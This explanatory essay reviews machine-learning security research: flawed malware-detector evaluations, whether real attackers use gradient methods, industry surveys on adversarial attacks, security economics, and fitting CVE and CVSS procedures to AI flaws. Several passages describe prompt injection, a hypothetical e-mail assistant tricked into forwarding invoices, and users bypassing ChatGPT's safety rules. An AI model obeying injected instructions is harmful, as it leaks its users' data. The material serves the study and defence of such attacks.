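In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much a careless test can inflate a detector's score. They studied malicious Android apps, for which some detectors had published scores of up to 0.99 out of 1. Researchers had usually tested these detectors by cross-validation, a standard machine-learning method that divides the data at random into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until each part has served as the test. This is reasonable if the data do not change over time, but malware does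 change, and it comes in families of similar variants. With a random split, a detector can be trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2014, and its training data will probably include a relative of almost every app in the test.

The score in question is $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of alarms that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of malware that the detector catches):

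$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The team collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. About 10% were malicious, in line with estimates of 6% to 19% for Android apps generally. They compared random splits with realistic chronological ones, in which they trained two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years. They also tried test sets that were 90% malware, because one of the published results came from a similar mixture.

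| Malware in both training and test sets | How the team split the apps | DREBIN, $F_1$ | MaMaDroid, $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 2014 for training, 2015–2016 for testing | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 90% | at random | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 2014 for training, 2015–2016 for testing | 0.94 | 0.96 |

With a realistic share of malware, putting the data in the right order lowers the detectors' $F_1$ scores from 0.91 to 0.58 and from 0.83 to 0.32. With 90% malware, the scores barely fall, but this doesn't show that the detectors work well. Labelling every app as malware would give a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 on such a test, for an $F_1$ of about 0.95. The detectors score about the same, at 0.94 and 0.96. On the realistic test, labelling every app as malware would score only 0.18.

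The results are probably still too optimistic. Pendlebury and colleagues excluded the roughly 13% of apps that a few antivirus programs had flagged, but too few to settle whether the apps were malicious. These apps are likely to be among the hardest to classify. Arp and colleagues, three of whom had worked on *TESSERACT*, later advised researchers never to remove such uncertain cases from a test set.

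Retraining on newer apps helps, but an extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that detectors may not stay consistent over time even with retraining. Retraining also costs money, because somebody has to decide which of the new apps are malicious. At a Dagstuhl seminar in July 2022, Fabio Pierazzi, one of the team, said that the security community had adopted cross-validation without a deep understanding of how change over time would affect it. His talk appears in the seminar report by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, *Security of Machine Learning*. Much of this change comes from malware authors trying to avoid detection, which cross-validation assumes nobody is doing.

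Arp and colleagues defined ten common pitfalls of this kind and had pairs of reviewers search for them in 30 papers published over ten years at the four main security conferences. Every paper had at least three. Sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Data snooping, where a model benefits from information it would not have in real use, was at least partly present in 73%. The papers discussed the pitfall in only 22% of cases.

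One of the experiments shows how a bad malware detector can still score well. Arp's team combined harmless apps from Google Play with malicious ones from Chinese app markets, a mixture that researchers can easily end up with by accident. The detector, DREBIN, caught 96% of the malware in this mixture, but only 85% when the malicious apps also came from Google Play. The web address of Google Play was one of the five features the detector relied on most to recognise harmless apps, so it had partly learned to tell where an app came from. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so someone who reported only accuracy would have missed the problem.

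The team chose the 30 papers as examples, so the percentages are not estimates for all security research. The reviewers also had to judge what counts as a pitfall. But they agreed closely, and all 49 authors who replied to the team's survey accepted that their own paper might have at least one of the problems. The most surprising result is that more than half the papers had an inappropriate threat model, at least in part, because security researchers are supposed to be good at describing attackers. They apparently overlooked this step for the models in their own tools about as readily as machine-learning researchers did.

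### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Even a well-run worst-case test may assume an attacker who doesn't exist. At the same Dagstuhl seminar, people from industry repeatedly told the academics that "real attackers guess". Several participants turned the remark into a paper for the first SaTML conference. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that this is why security teams have given adversarial machine learning a low priority. The team included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, so it could describe systems that academics rarely see.

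Facebook's defence against spam is one of their cases. Academic papers tend to describe a single model that reads a post and blocks it or lets it through. At Facebook that model is the last of four layers. The first three look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer caught him, so he learns little from a failure. Facebook also limits how often he can try. If the filter in the earlier example allowed only five attempts, his chance of success would fall from 63% to about 5%, at least until he got another account. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues similarly note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation when in practice those models are part of larger systems.

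The team also looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two team members looked through about 4,600 of them until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples, then studied those closely. The tricks were mostly crude, such as blurring or cropping a logo or leaving out the company's name, and phishers have used similar ones for decades. The team concluded that the phishers were unlikely to have used gradient calculations to make these pages, but admitted that it could not be certain without asking them.

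Apruzzese and colleagues saw only pages about which the detector was unsure, which is a bigger problem with this evidence than the one they admit. A fully successful attack would have left the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would probably never have reached an analyst or this study. A search of more than 1,600 reports in an AI incident database has a similar weakness. It returned two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but victims who do not notice an attack will not report it. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented the paper in February 2023, they answered the question in its title with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

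Their third case was a contest in which teams had 42 days to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would miss them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded completely. Researchers often measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries to the model, and the winning pair used the fewest, 320. But the pair did not finish until the last day, while someone working alone finished after 12 days with 608 queries. The winners had deliberately waited to see what others would do, so the dates exaggerate the difference in labour. Even so, a query count leaves out the hours and expertise an attack requires, which matter to a criminal.

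The contest also supports the other side. At least two of the successful teams relied on their knowledge of web pages, and a few hundred tries were enough to beat all seven detectors. Contestants saw a score after each attempt, which a real phisher normally would not see. Still, a detector that fails against clever guessing would hardly have done better in a full worst-case test.

Apruzzese and colleagues have stronger evidence about the research literature. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks on machine learning, or defences against them, from the four main security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used image data and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% tested a real system. The papers also differed in what they assumed the attacker knew. In some, a "white-box" attacker had both the model and the training data. In others, the attacker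 had only the model, which at least one further paper called a "grey-box" attack. Two white-box results may therefore involve attackers with different knowledge.

Reviewers may also unfairly favor papers that use familiar data. Biggio and colleagues include a talk in which Apruzzese described how leading security conferences rejected one of his papers four times, each time partly because reviewers said details about his datasets were missing, although they were in the appendix. He complained that papers using well-known benchmarks barely have to describe their data. This is one author's account of his own rejections, but it would help explain why so many people study the same image datasets.

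*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) takes the objection further. It reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. In some, a real attacker would not have achieved anything he wanted. In others, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear whether anyone else would have a reason to. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detection, where outsiders can neither see the model's gradients nor freely query it. The argument is convenient for this paper, which uses it to support doing without expensive defences.

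### The case for studying attacks before they are common

The best reply is that researchers use gradients to find out whether a weakness exists, and an attacker may find the same weakness another way. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could replace the gradient calculation with trial and error and otherwise proceed in much the same way. The paper assumes this and does not report any attacker doing it. The assumption is plausible, because a model's weaknesses exist whether or not anyone computes a gradient, and spammers in 2005 found many without using gradients.

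Timing also matters, which is why Biggio and Roli wanted designers to simulate attacks before releasing a system. At the Dagstuhl seminar, Kathrin Grosse reported from her interviews and surveys that poisoning and evasion had occurred in practice, though neither seemed frequent "(yet)". Prompt injection is the clearest example of an attack that moved from research into use. In 2023, when few assistants could do much damage, Greshake and colleagues described how it could work through outside material. By June 2026, the programme of Stanford Security Lab's conference included a talk by Palo Alto Networks on web-based prompt injection "observed in the wild" and one from CISPA on how prevalent it was.

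Prompt injection is only a partial success for worst-case research, because attackers can write it in ordinary English, which also fits the view that real attackers choose easy methods. There does not seem to be a comparable record of criminals using the nearly invisible changes to photographs that made the field popular, more than a decade after their discovery. Worst-case research can establish that an attack is possible, but it is much less reliable for predicting which attacks criminals will use.

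The disagreement is narrower than the title of the gradients paper suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they object to using the results to decide what a company should spend money on. For that decision, they want estimates of the attacker's costs and gains, the damage, and the price of a defence. Few papers supply these estimates. Of the 88 papers, 27% never mentioned cost, and only three gave a figure in money. Carlini (2021), who has broken many published defences, had already urged colleagues to attack and defend real systems and to look for assumptions "that are true in practice".

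Language models have made the two positions easier to combine. A simple program could find weaknesses in image classifiers far better than any person, so the strongest attack in a paper looked nothing like what a criminal would do. Nasr and colleagues report that skilled people routinely outdo automated methods when attacking language models. A person who works by guessing may therefore be the strongest attacker available, and a good worst-case test has to include such people. To test the e-mail assistant, testers would have skilled people play the fraudster, tell them how the defences work, and record how many attempts and hours they needed to obtain an invoice. A machine-learning engineer could use the result to compare two versions of the assistant, and a security engineer could compare the effort required with the value of the invoices.

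## What keeps companies and researchers from doing security work on AI?

Somebody at the firm would have to ask for that test of the e-mail assistant and pay for it. Researchers started asking companies about this kind of work around 2019 and found that few did any. Most of their interviews and surveys predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are more about spam filters and image classifiers than assistants and agents. They are still useful because several of the obstacles they report have little to do with the type of model.

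### Missing tools and unclear responsibility

In the first of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and whoever was responsible for securing the computers at each of 28 organisations. All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI important to the business. But 22 of the 25 that gave a clear answer said they lacked the right tools to secure it, and only six of the 28, all large organisations or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem. (The paper's introduction gives the number without tools as 25 of 28, perhaps because it includes three government bodies that gave no clear answer.) Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst, more worried about phishing and malware,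 said such attacks looked "futuristic".

These organisations should have been better prepared than most, since ten worked in cybersecurity, another twelve worked in sensitive fields such as healthcare and banking, and all had fairly mature machine-learning projects. Companies in general were probably further behind, although the sample included no start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe.

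For ordinary software, a security analyst has a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, programs that search code for known kinds of mistake, and logs that feed a central alarm system. Kumar and colleagues found little of this for machine learning. An analyst investigating a malfunctioning spam filter would have had no standard record of what had happened to it and no agreed procedure for finding out.

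Many people assumed that somebody else was already doing the security work. Security analysts often believed that the free machine-learning libraries from companies such as Google and Facebook had already been tested against attack, as they would expect of other software from the same companies. Ten of the organisations rented machine learning from a cloud provider, and one respondent expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

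*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) examines how people who build models think about attacks. The researchers interviewed 15 people from European start-ups for about 40 minutes each. Participants described one of their projects, drew its steps on a shared digital whiteboard, and marked where an attack might come in. The interviewers then described particular attacks and asked how these would work in the project. Four of the 15 placed responsibility for security elsewhere. One pointed to the client, and another called the model's security a "concern of the other teams".

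Participants also confused attacks on a model with ordinary break-ins. One, asked about backdoors planted through training data, took "backdoor" in its older sense and said the only way to install one would be through a tampered software library. Another began with altered inputs and ended up discussing cryptographic keys. This confusion could easily lead to the wrong defences. Someone who thinks an attacker has to break in first will rely on passwords and encryption, but a spammer can send a message to a spam filter without getting past either.

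Thirteen of the 15 mentioned an ordinary security measure that their company used. Eight mentioned a measure that would make an attack on the model harder, but the company had often adopted it for another reason. For example, one company retrained its model on uncertain cases to make it more accurate. Some companies therefore had better defences than they realised, but they could easily drop these measures when they became inconvenient if nobody regarded them as defences.

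Two large multinationals refused to take part after internal risk assessments, so the study covers only companies with fewer than 200 employees, apparently 11 of them. Nine of the 14 participants who gave their qualifications had doctorates, which makes it hard to blame the confusion on a lack of general education. (The paper dates the interviews to the middle of 2019 but adds that the COVID-19 pandemic forced the team to hold them online, so the year is probably a mistake.)

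### Doubts about the threat

Seven of Bieringer's 15 participants doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models. One, who worked in medicine, could not see what anyone would gain by fooling the model.

To find out how often attacks happened, many of the same researchers collected 139 questionnaires, mainly through online communities for machine-learning practitioners. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked whether participants had ever seen anyone get around an AI system at work. Of the 139, 24 (17.3%) had. Their descriptions, however, covered several quite different things:

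| What the participant described | Number of participants |
|---|---|
| An attack on the model or its training data | 5 |
| A data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Too little to tell | 9 |

Only 3.6% of the sample described an attack on machine learning. Two of the five cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving cars, and the participants themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the most detailed case, a partner organisation's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation, so they stalled or sabotaged the work. This was a real case of data poisoning that required no knowledge of mathematics.

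The 3.6% is a rough estimate. As many as 35 participants may have been academics with no industry experience, which would lower the figure, and participants couldn't report attacks they hadn't noticed. Some people who saw the questionnaire declined to fill it in because they knew too little about the subject or thought it irrelevant to them, so those who answered were probably more interested in security than most of their colleagues.

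Before mentioning any particular attack, Grosse and colleagues asked these participants for the most pressing security challenge in their daily work with AI. Even this group mentioned ordinary security problems, such as access control, more often (35 times) than attacks on machine learning (21 times). About half thought an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months was unlikely, and only 17.2% thought it likely.

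Ignorance is only part of the explanation. Participants who dismissed poisoning most often did so because nobody outside the company could touch the training data. One participant's data came from clinical studies run by the company itself, and such a company may be right to spend its money on access control. But this reasoning overlooks insiders, as the case of the data labellers shows.

Grosse and colleagues also included an invented threat in their survey, training data containing a pattern that would delete the model. Participants rated it less relevant than any of the real attacks, which suggests they were thinking about the questions. Some still reported high concern about it, so part of the concern in any such survey is probably a general feeling that AI is risky.

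Some participants confused security with safety. Six said that altered inputs were a relevant problem but not a security one, and one suggested that the cause might be overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. An engineer who takes this view will collect more data and retrain, which is a good remedy for accidents, but an attacker can keep looking for inputs that the retrained model gets wrong. Grosse and colleagues could not always tell attacks from accidents in the replies either, and a log of wrong answers will rarely show whether anybody intended them. The survey doesn't establish that this confusion leaves companies with weaker defences.

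The evidence is better on which companies do have defences. The questionnaire listed seven measures, including documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Participants reported more of them if they had seen someone get around an AI system, if they expected to become a target, or if their organisation had been using machine learning for longer. The size of the organisation made no significant difference. Since most of the incidents participants had seen were not clearly attacks on machine learning, companies seem to improve their defences after trouble of any kind. In a larger example, Kumar and colleagues recall that Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix security bugs after a worm struck its web server in 2001.

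### Who learns both subjects?

Participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning also reported more defensive measures and more concern about every real attack in the survey. Grosse and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because people who are already worried have more reason to learn about attacks. A company that hires such people may also have been careful before it hired them.

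Few people knew both fields well. Of the 139 participants, 82% said they knew about machine learning, 34.5% about security, and 17.3% about machine learning, security and attacks on learning systems. In Bieringer's smaller group, 12 of the 14 who answered had studied machine learning in lectures, in seminars or on their own, but only six had studied security and five had studied attacks on machine learning. The figures don't include what their degrees had required, so they cannot show whether universities failed to offer the courses or students chose others.

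Two further studies give similar reasons. "I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems" (Boenisch and colleagues, 2021) found low awareness of security among people who work with machine learning. (Later papers give its number of participants as either 72 or 83.) Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 people for a 2023 paper titled "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", a quote from one of them. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a key obstacle in that study was that practitioners had little exposure to attacks on machine learning systems or to the tools for dealing with them.

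Kakkad and colleagues ran their own survey to find out whether a person's background affects their concern about attacks. They report that a background in security went with greater concern, while a background in machine learning did not. The conclusion sounds plausible, but the survey had only 12 respondents. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Security education and security work experience gave 0.017 and 0.035. The two measures for machine learning gave 0.101 and 0.056, so "no link" rests partly on the tiny difference between 0.056 and 0.05. The team also ran six such tests, which raises the odds that one of them succeeds by luck. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

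$$\frac{0.05}{6} \approx 0.008$$

Neither security result passes at that level. The larger survey by Grosse and colleagues is better evidence that people who know more are also more concerned, although participants rated their own knowledge.

The same team wrote and tried out two capture-the-flag challenges for teaching the subject. In these exercises, students break into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. In one, the target is a chatbot that learns from what its users type, so a student can poison its training data by talking to it. A survey of students at Carnegie Mellon University found that the challenges interested them. It would be much harder to study whether students who enjoy these exercises go on to build safer systems.

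The gap between the two fields starts before university. In *AI Security Literacy*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) compared the frameworks that schools use to teach about AI and about cybersecurity. The AI frameworks mention security as part of ethics or social impact, if at all, and the cybersecurity frameworks predate attacks on AI. Yocam and colleagues proposed their own framework to fill the gap and chose the criteria by which the others fell short, but their basic observation is easy to check because anyone can read the frameworks.

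### What a company gains by securing a model

Training would not help much if companies had no reason to use it. One participant in the 2022 workshop behind the report by Musser and colleagues said that adding a model to a product takes two lines of code, whereas "adding defenses can take hundreds". This is one person's estimate, but it is plausible, because a developer can call a finished model from a library in a line or two, while few libraries offered much support for common defences.

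According to Musser and colleagues, most machine-learning libraries default to preparing images with functions that an attacker can exploit, even though safer ones are available. A model trained on images prepared one way will not work well on images prepared another way, so a developer who discovers the problem late may have to retrain the model. A security engineer could have avoided this with little effort by choosing a safer function at the start of the project.

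Economists of security have a more general explanation. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in 2001 that systems often fail because the people who could prevent a loss are not the people who bear it. Suppose a defence costs $C$ and lowers the chance of a successful attack from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The attack would cause a total loss of $L$, and the company that could install the defence would bear a share $s$ of it. The defence is worth having for everyone taken together if

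$$(p_0 - p_1)\,L > C$$

but it pays the company only if

$$s\,(p_0 - p_1)\,L > C$$

Suppose an €80,000 defence against prompt injection would lower the chance of a serious attack on the e-mail assistant from 30% to 10%, and such an attack would cost the developer and its customers €1 million in total. The defence prevents an expected loss of €200,000, so it is worth buying. But if the developer would bear only a fifth of the loss, the defence saves it only €40,000. A developer interested only in profit would not buy it, and the customers' invoices would remain at risk.

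Customers could raise $s$ by suing or by moving to a competitor. Musser and colleagues doubted in 2023 that American courts would do much. Sellers disclaim warranties, and negligence law often gives no remedy for purely financial losses, so almost no case had produced a clear ruling on liability for poor security. The Federal Trade Commission had pursued many companies for failing to protect customers' data, but no case had yet directly treated a vulnerable AI model as a failure of that kind. Moving to a competitor helps only if customers can tell which product is safer, which is unlikely when even experts have believed in published defences that later failed.

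Some companies may prefer not to know about flaws in their AI systems. Several workshop participants thought flaws in AI attract more attention than flaws in ordinary software, which gives a company a reason to keep quiet about them or avoid looking for them. Repairing AI is also less attractive because the company may have to retrain the model at considerable expense, and the new version may do worse at its normal work. A manager who orders a security test therefore risks having to choose between an expensive repair and knowingly selling a flawed product.

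Pressure to release products quickly is probably the most familiar explanation. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, a co-author of a consultation for the US National Academies, draws on the spread of the internet in the late 1990s. She expects security to keep receiving less attention than the release of new capabilities unless companies have incentives to provide it. There is also a little survey evidence. When Bieringer and colleagues asked which goals were on a company's checklist for AI, 13 of 14 participants named performance and six named security. But this doesn't show whether deadlines were the reason, and a start-up needs a working product before it has customers to protect.

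These economic arguments are persuasive, but most of the evidence for them in AI is expert opinion. The experts are not entirely independent, since Kumar, who led the Microsoft study, also helped organise the 2022 workshop. Anderson was also writing about information security in general. Misplaced incentives can explain why security gets too little money overall, but not why companies that were already paying for firewalls, encryption and security staff neglected their models. The missing tools and knowledge described in the surveys are specific to AI and seem to explain this better.

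### What a researcher gains by attacking a real system

Academics don't have products to sell, but their research has done little to fill the gap. At the 2022 Dagstuhl seminar, four of them (Apruzzese, Cinà, Mitrokotsa and Shmatikov) formed a working group to ask why research on the security of machine learning had so little effect in practice. Their account, in the seminar report by Biggio and colleagues, is mostly about incentives.

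Companies do not open most of their systems to outsiders. A researcher who gets an altered image past a commercial filter may not be able to tell whether the model or another part of the system failed. Attacking a system without the owner's consent can bring legal trouble when the researcher publishes. Getting consent can take months of correspondence, if the owner answers at all, and usually requires a confidentiality agreement. The owner may also update the model halfway through the experiment, which makes the results so far worthless.

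Researchers may get little reward for all this. Once the company has fixed the flaw, others cannot repeat the attack or improve on it, so they have little reason to cite the paper. An attack on a public collection of small photographs has none of these problems. Anybody can download the photographs, run the attack and try to improve on the result, and each attempt adds a citation. The working group thought this was why so many papers used benchmarks, some of them decades old, and why practitioners took so little notice.

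The group called its explanation a conjecture, and its evidence on citations is thin. It listed four papers on real systems, including attacks on Google's phishing filter and on a voice assistant's wake word. Each had fewer than 60 citations by July 2022, but many academics would be pleased with 50. One of the four had come out only the year before, and the group gave no figures for comparable papers on benchmarks. A proper test would compare papers that attacked real products with papers that did not, matched by year, venue and subject.

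The group's claims about legal risk and slow permissions are easier to believe without a count because its members were describing their own working conditions. Researchers who use AI to find flaws in ordinary software have similar complaints. *Bridging the Gap* (Wan, Saxe and colleagues, 2024), written from experience by Meta engineers and academics, says that university researchers lack realistic security data and expertise. It also cites a review of 55 papers on finding software flaws with deep learning, only about a quarter of which came with a publicly available tool. Both sides share responsibility when companies withhold the data academics need to study realistic problems and academics don't release working code that companies could adopt.

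Musser and colleagues add that academics, like companies, have incentives to chase small improvements in performance scores. They report that adversarial machine learning makes up less than 1% of academic AI research "by some counts", which is close to the figure of roughly 1% from the count of conference papers. A small share does not prove neglect, however, without some idea of how large it should be.

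Researchers concentrated on an attack that few companies considered their greatest threat. When Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most, ten chose data poisoning and six chose theft of the model. Only two chose adversarial examples, which had by far the largest literature, and none chose the version that involves altering physical objects such as road signs. The companies may not have chosen wisely, since Kumar and colleagues suspect that many had poisoning in mind because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was posting abuse within a day. But a security manager worried about poisoning or theft would have found most of the research irrelevant.

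### What has changed since language models spread

Few of the numbers above can be updated. Kakkad and colleagues published their survey in 2026, but they recruited some of its 12 respondents at a conference in 2023, and the group was too small to show a trend anyway. The best way to measure change would be to repeat Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire with a similar group of people. Without that, one has to judge each obstacle by how the conditions that produced it have changed.

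The shortage of tools and staff has eased, at least at the largest developers. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues asked for a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, like the one MITRE keeps for ordinary attacks, and MITRE has since set one up. They knew of only one company, Facebook, with a team whose job was to attack its own AI. By June 2026, staff from OpenAI and Google were speaking about attacks and defences at the Stanford conference. Much less is known about the hospitals, banks and small software firms that build on these companies' models, which are more like the organisations in the original surveys than the large developers are.

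The most common reason for dismissing attacks on a model's inputs has also become weaker. Eleven of Grosse's participants had said that outsiders could not reach the data going into their models. That may have been true of a model that sorted a company's own records, but when an assistant reads incoming e-mail, anyone who knows the address can write part of its input. Prompt injection now appears on real web pages, so presumably fewer security analysts would call the subject futuristic.

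Researchers can also reach commercial systems more easily. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, ordinary users were working together on prompts that bypassed its safety rules, without permission or special access. Many companies also run programmes that invite outsiders to look for flaws, which lowers the legal risk for those who follow the terms. A popular chatbot is a good subject for a paper too, since most readers have used it. But the Dagstuhl group's other complaints still apply. A researcher who attacks a chatbot through its public website cannot see which component failed, and the company can replace the model at any time.

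Unclear responsibility has probably become a bigger problem. A company that trained its own spam filter could retrain it, but the firm with the e-mail assistant rents its language model from a supplier, so it can't retrain the model and may not learn when the supplier changes it. The supplier doesn't know that the assistant can open the folder of unpaid invoices, and couldn't withdraw that permission anyway. If each expects the other to deal with prompt injection, as the renters of cloud services did in 2020, the assistant will keep forwarding invoices, and a researcher who discovers this will have to contact both companies.

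## Can the procedures for handling software vulnerabilities be used for AI?

For a flaw in ordinary software, that researcher could follow a well-established procedure. She reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it. The flaw gets a public identification number and a severity score, the maker releases a patch, and she publishes the details once customers have had time to install it. Engineers developed these steps for mistakes in code. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) examined what would happen if each step were applied to machine learning. They worked at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which handles such reports.

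Musser and colleagues later listed four ways flaws in AI differ from flaws in ordinary software. AI flaws arise from the training data and the training procedure together, so there is no faulty line of code to find. Patching a flaw may require retraining the model, or may be impossible. A flaw may last only until the next update, or exist in only one version of a model. People also often disagree about whether something is a flaw.

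Suppose the firm now sells its e-mail assistant to other companies. Two flaws in the assistant show where the existing system for handling vulnerabilities starts to fall short. The first is a buffer overflow in the ordinary software around the model. The program that opens attachments sets aside too little memory for long file names, so a carefully made attachment can overwrite neighbouring memory and let a stranger run commands on the server. Spring and colleagues mention a real buffer overflow in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and say the existing system handles such cases without difficulty. The second flaw is the prompt injection that gets the model to forward invoices.

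### Finding and reporting a flaw

A researcher can find the memory bug by sending the program malformed files until it crashes. Anyone with the same version will see the same crash, and a programmer can trace it to a particular line. The forwarding flaw is harder to diagnose. The researcher might find a sentence that works seven times out of ten without knowing why it works or how many other sentences would. As Musser and colleagues point out, nobody can test every input a user might give a model.

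A report of a flaw in an AI system has to describe exactly the conditions under which it occurred. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that the model's name is not enough. Claude, for example, has several families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most of the reporting forms the team examined asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. A developer who tests the wrong version may conclude that there is nothing to fix.

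She also has to work out who should get each report. She should report the memory bug to whoever maintains the attachment program, and the forwarding flaw to both the firm and the supplier of its model. If the same sentence works on several suppliers' models, each supplier needs a report. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases, and found forms with anywhere from 7 to 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

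The recipient of a vulnerability report may not respond. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), Boucher and colleagues told the makers of several commercial language-processing systems that a single invisible character could disrupt those systems. The researchers got little response, and most of the makers did not fix the problem at the time.

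### What should the number refer to?

The identification number comes from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, which MITRE has run since 1999. By August 2020 it had about 140,000 entries, and MITRE had authorised about 120 organisations to issue numbers. A security team may never hear of a flaw that has no CVE number, because the scanning programs companies use look up each installed product and list the CVE numbers that apply to it. When US rules require federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs and which accepts only flaws with a CVE number.

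The entry for the memory bug would name the attachment program and the affected versions. It is less obvious what to name for a flaw in a model. Spring and colleagues tried both the learning algorithm and the trained model.

Spring and colleagues' example of a flawed algorithm was gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights during training. CERT/CC had published a notice warning that attackers could make classifiers trained this way give wrong answers of the attacker's choice. Under the CVE rules, if there is no secure way to implement a specification, a single CVE number covers every product that uses it. Spring and colleagues concluded that the rules, read literally, called for giving the notice a number. Several of them and their colleagues at CERT/CC still thought it should not get one, because nobody owns gradient descent or is responsible for fixing it, and many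 organisations have a policy of promptly fixing anything with a CVE number. They would have preferred an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of general kinds of mistake.

A trained model is a more natural candidate for a CVE number because it usually has an owner and a version. Spring and colleagues used the example of a printed T-shirt that hid its wearer from two widely used person-detection models. Apple may have set a precedent in 2019, when a flaw in Face ID received a CVE number and Apple fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". But if a supplier retrains its model every few weeks, the flaw may disappear or change before anyone issues a number. Customers who have tuned their own copies may not have the flaw at all.

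Flaws are also hard to count. The rules give separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently. Suppose two differently worded e-mails both get the assistant to forward invoices. Until the supplier has retrained the model against one of them, it can't know whether the same fix will stop the other, so nobody can say whether the e-mails exploit one flaw or two.

### How severe is it?

Security teams have more flaws than they have time to fix, so they rank them. *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as the de facto standard for this. An analyst rates how easy the attack is and how much damage it does by choosing from short lists of options, and a formula turns the choices into a score from 0 to 10.

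Spring and colleagues scored the notice about gradient descent. They assumed that an attacker could work over a network, without special difficulty, without an account and without any action by the victim. In version 3.1 of the system, which they used, each of these choices has a fixed weight, and together they give the ease of attack:

$$E = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 3.89$$

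For the damage, they imagined a self-driving car that changes lanes and crashes. That means a serious loss of integrity and availability, with effects that spread beyond the model itself, and the formula for damage then gives $D \approx 5.76$. The score is

$$\min\{10,\; 1.08\,(D + E)\} = \min\{10,\; 10.42\} = 10$$

This is the highest score possible, and Spring and colleagues doubted it was reasonable. Analysts have to assume a "reasonable worst case", which is hard when the same algorithm could be used to steer a car or sort holiday photos.

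CVSS works better for the assistant because the worst case is known. The attack is just as easy, and the damage is a serious loss of confidentiality that extends from the model to the firm's files. That gives $D \approx 3.99$ and a score of 8.51, which CVSS rounds up to 8.6. The memory bug, which gives a stranger control of the server, would score about 9.8. If the same language model only wrote limericks, with no files to leak and nothing to damage, its tendency to follow stray instructions would score 0. A CVSS score therefore makes sense for a product that contains a model but is of little use for assessing the model on its own.

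An attack that works seven times out of ten doesn't fit either complexity rating well. The forwarding flaw scores 8.6 if the analyst rates its complexity low and 6.8 if the analyst rates it high. Low seems the better choice, since a fraudster can send another e-mail if the first one fails.

Ordinary software flaws already strain the system. Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *From Description to Score*, say that scoring by hand is laborious and often depends on the analyst's interpretation, and that the backlog of entries is growing. In April 2026 NIST changed how it runs its vulnerability database because of record growth in CVE entries, according to the title of a notice cited in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026). Flaws in models would probably add little to the workload, since Spring and colleagues expected at most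 several hundred a year, compared with the 20,000 CVE numbers issued in 2019. Each might take longer to assess, though, because few analysts know both machine learning and security.

### Patching and publishing

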